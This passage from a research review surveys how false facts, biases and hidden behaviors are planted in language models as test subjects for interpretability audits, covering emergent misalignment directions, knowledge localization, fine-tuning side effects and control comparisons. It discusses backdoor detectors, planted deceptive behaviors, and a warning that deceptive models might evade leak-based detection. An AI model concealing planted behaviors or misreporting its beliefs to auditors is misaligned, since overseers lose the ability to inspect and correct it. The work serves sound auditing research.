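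The switched-on facts held up less well when a user challenged them. In one test, a user asks about a fact, then twice tells the model that reliable sources contradict it. The original model almost never held on to a false fact from the tag. The trained model did so in 47% of conversations, and in 55% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. Models trained on a single fact held on to it more often than either.

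The researchers also looked for signs of disbelief in the activations. They used the Jacobian lens to decode the middle layers and counted how many of the top ten tokens were words like "false" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. In the original model, the average count just after a false fact was 0.53, compared with 0.007 after a true one. In the trained model it was about 0.01 in both cases. A model trained on one false fact also gave a count near zero for that fact, but 0.32 for false facts that the researchers had planted in other models.

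By this measure, the model represents a fact from the tag much like a true one, yet it stops asserting about half of these facts after two objections. The count also didn't predict which facts it would stop asserting, except in the version with reinforcement learning, where it was more likely to stop asserting facts with higher counts. A low count therefore shows that the model isn't marking the fact as false while processing it, but doesn't show that the fact is deeply stored.

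Training may also have made the model less likely to flag falsehoods in general. When the researchers put other false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 in the original model and about 0.3 in the trained ones. The researchers also acknowledge that the reinforcement learning rewarded the model for not mentioning its source, so the model may have learned to leave the prompt out of its answers without believing the fact any more firmly.

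### Learning from documents and from context

A deeply stored belief should also affect what a model learns later. *Shallow Beliefs* trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, to keep them from becoming misaligned when they later learned to hack. Before it learned to hack, Llama 3.3 70B passed tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. It endorsed the claim when asked, applied it to related tasks, and defended it in debate. It also judged its own reward hacking more favorably than the original model did. However, models that learned to hack still became misaligned.

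A system prompt that described the hacking as acceptable during training prevented most of the misalignment. But models trained on the documents became more misaligned than those trained with no precautions, with average misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five. If the documents had given the model the belief that the hacking was acceptable in a form it could use, they should have worked like the prompt.

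Documents could influence later learning when they created a new association. In another experiment, documents linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models adopted those views after learning to hack. The researchers conclude that SDF can add a connection but has trouble overriding an existing one, such as the one between reward hacking and bad behavior, which they suggest their documents may even have strengthened. The same claim affected learning very differently in a prompt than in documents, even though the documents appeared to have planted it successfully.

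This result seriously weakens the three tests as proof of deep storage. But the claim about reward hacking is a judgment about conduct, and the result may not apply to simpler facts about concrete or elections. Researchers could run a similar check on a factual claim by training the model further on a related topic and seeing whether it builds on the planted fact or the original one.

### Which planted facts can stand in for natural knowledge

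Planted facts about events after the model's knowledge cutoff are the closest substitutes for natural knowledge. Models use them in many contexts, and even the stricter probe can't separate them from true statements, so they are a sensible choice for testing methods that read truth from activations. But they don't replace any earlier knowledge, so they can't be used to test how well a method works on a belief that conflicts with what the model learned before. Researchers should also report how often the original model already favored the false version.

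False events dated before the cutoff do replace existing knowledge, and models usually keep asserting them when challenged. Since the stricter probe detected two of the five, researchers should check each event before using it in a test that requires planted facts to be represented like natural knowledge. Subtle facts are good test cases for an auditor who can only question the model, because the model keeps asserting them in conversation. They are less suitable for testing white-box methods, which might detect whatever difference the stricter probe found.

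The cake fact, though used in many studies, is a poor substitute for natural knowledge. It belongs to the class of false facts that models criticize most readily and that probes most easily distinguish from true ones. A method that finds 450°F may be detecting the conflict with 350°F, and most natural knowledge involves no such conflict. Researchers who use the cake model for convenience should repeat the test on a more plausible fact, such as the Kansas vote, before concluding that the method can find ordinary beliefs.

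## Whether planted content sits in fewer places than natural content

A planted fact might also be easier to find than a natural one because it takes up less of the network. The cake model learned 350°F from recipes scattered through its pretraining text, along with everything else it knows about ovens, but learned 450°F in one short training run on a single topic. Some researchers ask whether planted content is more "localized", but the word has three meanings, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

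### Three meanings of "localized"

"Localized" can mean that the content depends on only some of the model's components. For example, the cake model's planted temperature would be localized in layers 30 to 40 if disabling those layers erased it and disabling other layers did not. The word can also mean that the content shifts activations along only one or a few directions, whichever layers produce the shift. Finally, it can mean that a small change to the weights is enough to plant the content.

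A rank-1 adapter is an example of a small change that can reach the whole network. It adds the product of two vectors, b and a, to a weight matrix W, so that for an input h the matrix computes

(W + baᵀ)h = Wh + (a·h)b

The adapter can therefore move the matrix's output only along b, by an amount that depends on how well the input matches a. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, the two vectors contain 16,384 numbers, compared with 67 million in W. But researchers usually attach adapters to several matrices in every layer, so in Llama 3.3 70B the change would affect all 80 layers, and each adapted matrix would have its own direction b. Retraining one matrix of this size in full changes only one layer, but it involves 67 million numbers and can move the output in any direction.

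Content can also depend on a few directions without depending on a removable set of weights. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Nadaf first ran the same response through an unaltered 14-billion-weight Qwen model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf reduced many such differences to a few directions, out of the 5,120 available at each layer.

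Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing equally many random directions made no difference. Removing them from the weight updates instead had no effect. Three attempts to edit the weights after training also left the misalignment in place. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the signal re-formed in the directions the edit had cleared. The experiments cover a single model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training data, so the intervention may be less specific to misalignment than the drop to zero suggests.

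### Planting a fact with a rank-1 adapter

Slocum and colleagues showed that a change as small as a rank-1 adapter can plant a false fact, although the adapters worked well only after ten passes over the 40,000 documents and much less well after one. At the usual batch size of eight documents, ten passes take 50,000 training steps, compared with 5,000 for one pass. They suggest that these models could be useful for studying fine-tuning through the change in the weights, since a rank-1 change leaves much less to inspect.

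The rank-1 adapter evidently has enough capacity to store the fact, because the same adapter succeeds with more training. Its poor result after one pass must come from slow learning.

This doesn't show that the knowledge is stored in one place. The cake model's original weights already encode what an oven is, how to write a recipe and what 450°F means. The adapter only has to change which temperature the model connects with cakes. When the model estimates a bakery's maintenance budget, it still uses billions of original weights to work out how heat affects an oven. The researchers also chose the adapter's low rank, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary fine-tuning would have made an equally small change.

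According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), earlier studies produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. That change would be small and confined to one place in the model, yet the resulting behavior appears across many subjects.

### Different training data, similar directions

Emergent misalignment is also the best-studied case of planted content that follows a single direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, had GPT-4o write ordinary questions about a topic such as medicine, with a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned models on these answers, then averaged the models' activations on misaligned and aligned responses and subtracted one average from the other:

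v = mean(h on misaligned responses) − mean(h on aligned responses)

Adding the vector v to the activations of an unaltered model made it misbehave, and projecting v out of a misaligned model's activations made its answers normal again. A vector from one model also worked on models trained on other datasets, and vectors from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8. The effect was strongest in the middle layers.

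The researchers then asked why a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't simply learn to give bad medical advice. Mixing in good advice on other subjects failed to keep the behavior narrow. They succeeded by adding a KL penalty for changing the model's answers in other domains, so a narrow solution does exist. They compared it with the general one on three measures:

- **Efficiency.** The general solution reduces the training loss more for a given size of weight change.
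- **Stability.** Disturbing its direction raises the training loss less.
- **Significance.** For a given size of weight change, it has a larger effect on the model's predictions about pretraining text.

These measures make it plausible that training drifts toward the general solution because it is easier to reach and keep. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and they haven't tested whether the measures predict how a new model will generalize. They also did no pretraining experiments, so their suggestions about its role remain hypotheses.

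If the general direction exists before fine-tuning, the training may mostly strengthen it. Nadaf's results support this. The directions came from a model that had never had the harmful training, and adding them to that model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. A method could therefore correctly find such a direction without revealing that the training data were about medicine.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) later disputed how general the shared direction is. They extracted directions from Olmo and Qwen models with about 32 billion weights and found that these agreed closely only when the datasets had a similar format.

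| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

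Projecting the insecure-code direction out of the medical model made that model more misaligned. This conflicts with the results of Soligo and colleagues, who include an insecure-code model among those that share the direction. The two teams used different models, which may explain the disagreement. The safer conclusion is that fine-tunes on similar kinds of conversation often converge on similar directions, but researchers shouldn't assume that a direction from one planted model will work on another.

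Shared directions also don't guarantee shared components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, across three fine-tunes of a Qwen model with three billion weights. Three of the five most important heads were the same in all three models, but activations transferred at those heads from one model to another only partly served the same function. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for any stable internal signature of emergent misalignment. In its initial experiments, a few good examples removed the misalignment almost at once, but the paper traces most of this effect to a difference in response length between the datasets. An apparent internal signature could have a similarly trivial cause.

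It is unclear how much of this applies to false facts. A model may already have a direction for reckless speakers, but it presumably has none for a specific false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. Minder and colleagues found a constant activation shift on unrelated text, which is also a direction, but it mostly revealed the topic of the training data rather than the planted claim.

### Where models store natural facts

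To say that planted facts are more localized, researchers would need to know how localized natural ones are. For some time they had what looked like an answer. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing*, which searches for the activations that carry a fact. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. The researcher then runs the noisy prompt again, restores the original activations at one token for a few neighboring layers, and measures how far the probability recovers:

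effect = p(Seattle | noisy prompt, restored activations) − p(Seattle | noisy prompt)

On average, the effects were largest in the MLPs of fairly early layers. Meng and colleagues therefore edited facts there with ROME, a method that makes a rank-1 change to one MLP matrix. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, already knew. The usual editing methods target layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts traced to other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers then used ROME, an editing method, to replace each fact with a false one at nine layers. At every layer except the last, the edits achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability.

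Tracing a fact to a layer didn't predict that editing would work better there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, because some layers suit editing better whatever the fact. Adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful for edits that erased or strengthened a fact instead of replacing it. The result was also nearly the same for facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, even when the edit covered all those layers.

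Hase and colleagues suggest this happens because information accumulates from layer to layer, so an edit in one place can override what other layers contribute. A given fact could be stored in many layers but happens to be stored in only some of them. Causal tracing may still correctly identify where activations carry the fact, but that doesn't establish where a change to the weights will alter it. A rank-1 edit to one layer can also replace a natural fact, so the small size of a successful change, such as the rank-1 adapter, doesn't distinguish planted facts from natural ones.

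Later work studied facts that models learn during fine-tuning. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out that replacing an activation also erases whatever earlier layers contributed to it, so they instead switch between the original and fine-tuned weights while the model reads a sentence. They trained four models on about 10,000 examples about films, which teach, for instance, which two actors star together. They then gave each model one actor's name and checked whether the other actor was among its top five predictions.

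Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the accuracy, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some cases either place was enough. The model can attach the co-star to the first actor's name while reading it, or recall the co-star just before answering. In Gemma and Llama, recall just before the answer depended mainly on the MLPs and attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. Results were similar when the training contradicted real film casts. Even a simple planted fact can therefore have two partly redundant routes, and a method that finds only one of them misses part of how the model produces the answer.

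Comparing this with earlier work on natural facts doesn't isolate the effect of the facts' origin, because the studies also differ in method. Geva and colleagues found in 2023 that disabling attention harmed recall more than disabling the MLPs did, whereas Nief and colleagues found a larger role for the MLPs and attribute the difference to the method.

Fine-tuning can also move the mechanisms a model already has. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked the circuits for several tasks while fine-tuning two models, one with seven billion weights and one with eight billion. The important attention components changed substantially, even for tasks the models already did well, but the MLPs changed much less. Circuits found in the original model may therefore be out of date after fine-tuning, although the smaller changes in the MLPs suggest that this is less of a problem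 for factual knowledge than for skills.

Some natural content is probably more spread out than any single fact. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes a memorized paragraph as spread over many triggers that are entangled with the model's general language abilities. But planted content can also be spread out. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) deliberately gave some training examples wrong labels and found that models shifted these examples toward the wrong label gradually over many layers. The layers that mattered most varied by task.

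### From compact content to diffuse content

A method that finds a compact planted fact may still miss natural content spread over many components. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) came closest to testing this directly in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, using two benchmarks. In the first, they trained new information into a small, known set of weights and checked whether each method identified those weights. In the second, they used passages that models had memorized in pretraining. The correct weights for these passages are unknown, so they removed the neurons that a method identified and measured whether the model lost the passage.

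The two benchmarks ranked five methods consistently, which is encouraging for using planted content to choose between methods. But *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) notes that in the second benchmark, removing the neurons for one passage often damaged the model's memory of others. Both benchmarks also tested only whether methods could find where known text was stored, whereas an auditor has to discover what the content is.

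How well a result carries over from planted to natural content probably depends on what the method reads. Interpreting the vectors of a rank-1 adapter benefits directly from the small size of the change, and a fact learned in pretraining has no equivalent to inspect. A probe or an activation oracle that reads activations while the model answers a question depends less on how the fact is stored, because the baking temperature has to reach the last token before the model can output it, wherever it is stored. These methods help only if the auditor thinks to ask about baking.

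Two comparisons would test the inference more directly. The first would apply the same localization technique to natural and planted facts that the same model asserts equally firmly. Hase and colleagues traced natural facts and Nief and colleagues studied fine-tuned ones, but they used different techniques and mostly different models. The second would plant one fact with weight changes of different sizes and score the same interpretability methods on each version. Slocum and colleagues' rank-1 and rank-64 models would be a good starting point because both hold their facts strongly, but the published comparison measures only belief. The closest existing evidence comes from Minder and colleagues, who found that updating all the weights left slightly stronger traces than training an adapter. If smaller weight changes were easier to detect, the adapter should have left the stronger traces.

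## What else the fine-tuning changes

Training a model on one fact or behavior usually changes other things about it. A model trained to recommend baking cakes at 450°F might also get worse at holding a conversation, or start answering everything in bullet points. These side effects aren't on the list of trained facts and behaviors used to score interpretability methods.

A method can then succeed by detecting a side effect, such as training text that the cake model recites at random. A grader can also mark a correct answer wrong, for example if an activation oracle reports that the model now favors bullet points and the grader knows only about the temperature. Finally, a method that works on undamaged models may fail because fine-tuning has damaged this one.

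### Measuring the damage

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues propose that before using a model with a planted behavior, researchers check that it shows the behavior, keeps its other abilities, and has outputs and activations that look natural.

| What they check | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Planted behavior | Share of relevant prompts that produce it, and share of matched prompts without the trigger that do |
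| General knowledge | Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects |
| Chat quality | Score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to 80 questions |
| Natural reasoning | How often a language model can tell the planted model's written reasoning from the original's |
| Natural activations | Share of tokens decoded from activation differences on unrelated text that relate to the planted content |

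For models with a specialty, such as medicine, they add a test of knowledge in that field.

They convert every measure except the first to a scale where 1 means indistinguishable from the original model. Knowledge and chat quality are ratios to the original's score, capped at 1. The activation score is 1 minus the share of relevant tokens. For reasoning, both models solve school math problems, and the researchers keep only problems that both get right, so that the solutions differ only in how they are written. A judge sees a few labeled examples from each model and then classifies new ones with accuracy d. The score is

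min(2(1 − d), 1)

A judge who can only guess is right half the time, which gives a score of 1. A judge who is right 75% of the time gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gives 0.

All of this assumes that a model is natural if it resembles the original. That is reasonable for a small addition like a fact about baking, but a company's own training could change a model's style and knowledge together. Wang and colleagues also warn that developers might optimize for these scores without making their models more realistic.

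### The Pando models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car described by ten attributes, such as brand, price and horsepower. A simple rule is to buy any car from 2010 or earlier, and the most complex rules test four attributes. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some to give a false explanation, and some only to answer yes or no.

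An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one interpretability method, then had to predict other decisions. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they didn't, methods that measure how strongly each attribute influences the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

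Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the car-buying models that had learned only to answer yes or no. These models kept about 95% to 98% of the original model's general knowledge, but their chat quality was 85.7% of the original's. Their reasoning naturalness was only 46.7%, because the judge could identify their reasoning about 77% of the time. Chat quality fell as the rules became more complex, from about 90% of the original's for rules with one attribute to 80% for rules with four. When the researchers asked one of these models to explain a decision, it gave no explanation.

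They then retrained all 80 models with DPO. Each model learned the same rule as before, from the same number of examples and with the same size of adapter, and had to apply it with at least 95% accuracy. Depending on the complexity of the rule, chat quality rose to 92–95% of the original model's, and reasoning naturalness to 84–93%. Much of the earlier damage therefore came from how the models had learned the rule, not from the rule itself.

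Mixing unrelated text into the training data did not prevent the damage. In the three tested Pando models whose training data included general chat, chat quality was about 77% to 81% of the original model's. With web text, it was about 62% to 63%. The judge could identify the reasoning of these models at least 96% of the time. Six models are a small sample, but they show that mixing, which made planted facts less conspicuous in earlier experiments, can itself cause damage.

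### When damage makes a method look worse

Wang and colleagues found several cases where a damaged model was harder to audit, although one would expect it to be easier because it stands out more. Two of their cake models gave the planted baking advice about 71% of the time, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation while the other answered normally. The logit lens showed baking-related words more often in the model that answered normally.

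They looked for this pattern in 19 planted models from the study by Szablewski and colleagues, comparing models with the same planted behavior. The logit lens worked better on models with more general knowledge (correlation 0.76), better chat quality (0.61) and more natural reasoning (0.58), but only when it was applied to the planted model's raw activations. When it was applied to differences from the reference model, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.16. The activation oracle showed no clear relationship either way.

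Most of the 0.76 correlation comes from the difference between models trained with DPO and models trained directly on transcripts or documents. The DPO models kept more knowledge and were easier to read with the logit lens, but DPO could have made them easier to read for some other reason. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that damage obscures planted content.

The retrained Pando models provide a better comparison because each has a counterpart with the same rule. Wang and colleagues tested whether changes in the four scores after retraining predicted changes in each method's accuracy. For the logit lens, the scores explained 25% of the variation beyond what the number of attributes in the rule explained, and models that recovered more knowledge and chat quality gained more accuracy. The relationship was weaker for circuit tracing and could disappear when the researchers left out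 a single model. For the other seven tools, including two baselines, no relationship was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

In one of these models, the hidden rule rejected BMWs 84% of the time. Before retraining, the logit lens showed BMW tokens at middle ranks regardless of the model's decision. After retraining, it showed them near the top in the six cases where the model rejected a BMW, and not at all in the two where it accepted one. The agent had usually concluded that only price mattered. After retraining, it recovered a rule with both brand and price in four of five attempts, and its accuracy in those attempts rose from about 56% to about 75%.

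In a simpler comparison of the original 80 models, more capable models seemed easier to audit with almost every method. But the same was true for an agent that saw only ten decisions and used no interpretability method. Every decision followed the rule, so the model's chat quality could not have affected this agent. The researchers traced the pattern to the rules. Some rules that formally test three attributes really depend on one, such as whether the car is used. A rule like that is easier to guess and also does less damage to the model that learns it. Once the researchers controlled for how well a single attribute could predict the decisions, no correlation between capability and accuracy remained.

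### Averaging the weights

Researchers want the planted behavior to be strong while every other score stays above some minimum. Training for all of these goals at once is expensive and unstable. Wang and colleagues instead train only for the behavior and then average the result with the original model, which lacks the behavior but has perfect scores on everything else:

W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_planted

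If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and q is 0.8, the merged weight is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.58, so the model keeps 80% of the change. With an adapter, researchers get the same result by multiplying the adapter's contribution BA by q, without further training.

This helps if the side effects fade faster than the behavior as q falls. In one model that recommends aggressive treatment to young patients, the behavior was about as common at q = 0.8 as at q = 1 (just over 70% of relevant questions). It became too rare only at q = 0.6 and below. As q fell, medical accuracy and the naturalness of the model's reasoning moved back toward the original model's levels.

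Merged models had the highest average scores for all three planted medical biases, but the margins were small. For the age bias, merging raised the average from 0.958 to 0.970, mostly by restoring medical accuracy. For the other two biases, the models trained with DPO were already so close to the original that merging gained at most half a percentage point. Merging is a precaution that takes little effort, but most of the improvement over ordinary training came from DPO.

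### Biased medical models

The three biases are meant to resemble faults that a medical model could acquire by accident. One model tends to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, one recommends aggressive treatment when the patient is young, and one recommends low doses when the patient is Asian. Wang and colleagues planted them in a Llama model with eight billion weights, using 1,500 multiple-choice questions about the relevant kind of patient and 500 about other patients. In half of the 1,500, the biased answer was also medically correct. The model could have scored well without learning the bias if that answer had always been correct, and training would have taught it bad medicine if the answer had always been wrong.

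A model passed only if it showed the bias often enough with the relevant patients and rarely enough with others, and 163 of 603 candidates did. Those trained with DPO kept 10 to 17 percentage points more of the original model's medical accuracy than those trained directly on the biased answers. Adding a KL penalty to the direct training didn't close the gap, so DPO's advantage must come from something else.

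But plain DPO often failed to plant the biases. Aggressive settings left models repeating one token or stopping after a few words. Adding a term that rewards the chosen answer's own probability fixed this. For the age bias, it raised the average rate of biased answers from 17% to 63%.

Mixing in chat data made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons because the models picked up the style of the added conversations. With one dataset, 11.1% of their math solutions contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Models trained on the chat data alone showed a similar decline in naturalness, so the medical training wasn't responsible. The planted biases left almost no trace in the activations even without mixing, so there was nothing for mixing to fix. Training the cake models on documents did leave clear traces, but mixing didn't help. About 25% of the decoded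 tokens were relevant with mixing and 23% without. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without another reason to do so.

The researchers then had a language model audit all 163 models. They told the auditor that each model had been fine-tuned for medicine and might be biased, and gave it ten of the model's answers to start with. They balanced these so that biased answers were wrong about as often as the others, since otherwise the auditor could have found the bias just by studying the mistakes. The auditor could then question the model and use white-box tools. A second language model graded its conclusion from 1 to 5.

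The race bias was easiest to find and the age bias hardest, largely because the models, in their reasoning, mentioned the patient's race as a reason in 79% of biased answers, gender in 44% and age in only 9%. White-box tools helped with race, but steering toward honesty made the age audits worse. In one case the steered model mentioned lithium, a drug not in the question. The auditor then looked for a link between bipolar disorder and lithium, never tested the patient's age, and scored 1.00 instead of 3.11.

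As Wang and colleagues conclude, their measures predict how well an audit will go, but only in a weak sense, because the direction of the correlation depends on the bias. The Jacobian lens revealed more in race-bias models with higher medical accuracy (correlation 0.49) but less in gender-bias models with better chat quality (−0.40). Only one of 60 correlations between the measures and the auditor's grades remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Researchers can use the scores to identify a model that is too damaged to use, but not to determine how much to adjust a method's result.

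### Damage in other released models

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) covers three more groups: models trained to play characters, the AuditBench models, and models with emergent misalignment. Most scored nearly as well as their original models on MMLU, but they were worse at following instructions and predicting web text, and their preferences were less coherent. No model stayed close to its original on every test, so a good MMLU score doesn't mean that fine-tuning left a model's other abilities and preferences intact.

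Some AuditBench models based on Qwen also had trouble writing out their reasoning. A model trained to defer to users formatted its reasoning correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%, and sometimes filled it with unrelated words. An AuditBench researcher replied that the team had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, in a new chat format, and that their main results came from Llama. Another reader objected that a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow instructions less precisely, and that predicting web text is a poor test of any assistant. These objections are fair, and "fried" is too strong for several of the models.

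The training data that leaked into the models' responses are harder to explain away. The Qwen models trained on documents about PRISM-4, an invented assistant, mentioned it or its fictional developer in 15.2% of 18,584 responses. Arcadia Alignment had 300 of these mentions checked, and 41% had no connection to the prompt. About half of these unrelated mentions described the model's hidden behavior as an established fact. When asked what inspired an author to write a book, the flattering model answered that it was PRISM-4's habit of offering personalized praise.

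An auditor can exploit this. Another team described a tool that generates many responses and ranks them by how much more likely they are under the planted model than under a reference model. In a reply to Arcadia Alignment, the team reported that an auditor with this tool found 73% of AuditBench behaviors on average, more than with any other tool tested. The team also warned that a future deceptive model would not leak in this way, so a high score may be weak evidence that the tool can find real deception.

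### Behavior nobody meant to plant

Fine-tuning can also create a new behavior as a side effect, as in emergent misalignment. If a model trained on bad medical advice also becomes hostile in unrelated conversations, an auditor who reports the hostility gets no credit when the answer key lists only the bad medical advice.

Studies of emergent misalignment usually report how many responses are coherent as well as how many are misaligned, since incoherent responses could otherwise be mistaken for misaligned ones. But a coherent response can still be much worse than the original model's. Arcadia Alignment found that emergently misaligned models lost preference coherence at every size tested, though they lost less when the original model had little of it.

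Planting facts may change a model's other behavior less than planting attitudes. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares models trained on liberal or conservative conversations with models trained on synthetic documents about subjects such as factory farming. The political conversations also changed the models' behavior on a gender-bias task, while the documents changed only the sentiment of answers to directly related questions. This is some reason to plant facts when a test needs a model with few other changes, although Slocum and colleagues found that documents could influence quite distant tasks.

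### New facts that spoil old ones

Teaching a model new facts can make it forget others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. They tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on these reached 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the finding, first reported in 2024, that training on unfamiliar facts increases false answers.

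To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues assigned invented places to countries, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. The model lost about 10 points on real places after learning 10,000 facts about places with realistic names, and about 2 points after learning as many about places with codes. After a million facts, it lost 39 points with realistic names and at most 4 with codes. A shortage of storage space can't explain the difference, because the model learned the same number of facts in both cases.

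Their explanation is that similar names have similar internal representations. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for the answer "Greece" to a question about Milan changes by approximately

η · c · (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

Here η is the learning rate, c depends on the answers involved, and each k is the vector representing a place. The more the vectors overlap, the more training on the new fact shifts the model's answer for Milan toward Greece. Making names gradually less realistic reduced both the overlap and the forgetting, as the formula predicts.

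Penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier copy's output probabilities cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Restricting the weights, with either a penalty on weight changes or low-rank adapters, worked much worse. Weight averaging also limits how far the weights move, so it may protect facts close to the planted one less well than it protects chat quality. Wang and colleagues' measures don't cover those facts.

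Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, studied replacing existing facts, which is closer to the cake case. They took more than 430,000 facts from Wikipedia and linked any two that shared a person, place or thing. They then taught models a falsehood, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, and asked about facts up to five links away. The models made errors at every distance, and were most likely to get facts wrong when the answers were popular, meaning shared by many other facts.

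Names with similar spelling were more vulnerable, but they made up less than 1% of the pairs. Among the 90% of pairs with little similarity in spelling, about 35% of previously correct answers became wrong. This is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' result, because two cities can have differently spelled names and similar representations. Both studies used short questions and answers instead of long documents, so the cake model may be less affected. Asking it about oven temperatures for bread, biscuits and roast chicken would be an easy check.

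### What researchers can anticipate

Researchers can estimate some side effects before training by measuring how much the names in a new fact overlap with names the model knows, and how popular the neighboring facts are. Zhang and colleagues used popularity to choose a small set of facts to protect during training, which reduced forgetting. For changes in behavior, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) sets up a more open-ended test. A language model reads a dataset and predicts what surprising behavior training on it would cause, and a judge compares the prediction with what the trained model does.

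Other side effects, including lost knowledge, poor conversation and unnatural reasoning, can be measured only after training, though still before anyone tests an interpretability method. The reasoning test is especially useful because the judge doesn't need to know in advance what has changed, so it can catch changes nobody predicted, such as the bullet lists.

Tests catch rare or odd effects mostly by luck. A knowledge exam would not have revealed that some AuditBench models invented user messages. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the training data and checked three retrained models. These models followed instructions 95.4% as well as the original and no longer invented messages, but they occasionally produced inappropriate content, such as a sexual term in an unrelated answer. If a model does something like this once in a thousand responses, a test with 80 responses has about an 8% chance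 of showing it.

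## What comparisons a fair test needs

Suppose an investigator examines the cake model with an activation oracle and concludes that the model believes cakes bake at 450°F. The conclusion is correct, but the oracle may have contributed little to it. The investigator might have given the same answer about any model, or worked it out from the model's ordinary responses. Researchers can test these possibilities by repeating the procedure on models that differ from the cake model in one respect, or by repeating it without the oracle.

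### Models to compare with

One comparison is with the original model, before anyone planted anything in it. If the investigator reports 450°F for that model too, the answer doesn't come from the planted fact. This check matters even more for behaviors, because the original model may already show them. The small OLMo model mentioned submarines in 20.7% of its responses to military prompts even before Szablewski and colleagues planted the submarine habit in it.

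Testing unaltered models also shows whether a method can report that it found nothing. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports that a backdoor detector raised false alarms on 12 of 48 models without a backdoor. In AuditBench, the agent's instructions are to identify the planted behavior, so it isn't set up to answer that there is none, which would be the right answer for an unaltered model.

The cake model also differs from the original simply because it has been fine-tuned. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compares models trained on correct answers with models trained on plausible but incorrect ones, using the same settings and the same number of examples. Training an adapter left a substantial trace in the activations whether the answers were correct or incorrect. A detector that separates planted models from their originals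 may therefore be detecting the adapter. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, call for "placebo controls" to separate the effect of a specific intervention from general drift during training. A placebo for the cake model would have an adapter of the same size, trained for the same number of steps on documents on various subjects that contain no false claims.

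A placebo of this kind can't show whether a method has found the false temperature or only the topic of baking. Testing that requires a second model, trained on documents of the same style and length that give the true temperature, 350°F. The usual document pipeline can easily produce these, because it can start from a true description of the world as well as a false one. A method that yields "baking" for both models has picked up the topic, but if it yields 450°F for the model trained on the false temperature and nothing unusual for the other, it has picked up the planted falsehood. Slocum and colleagues planted true facts alongside false ones in their probe experiment for a similar reason.

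The investigator may also be guessing from memory. Investigators are often language models, and the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F appears in many papers, so an investigator that sees the word "baking" might simply recall that temperature. Researchers can check by planting a different false temperature, such as 300°F, and seeing whether the investigator still answers 450°F.

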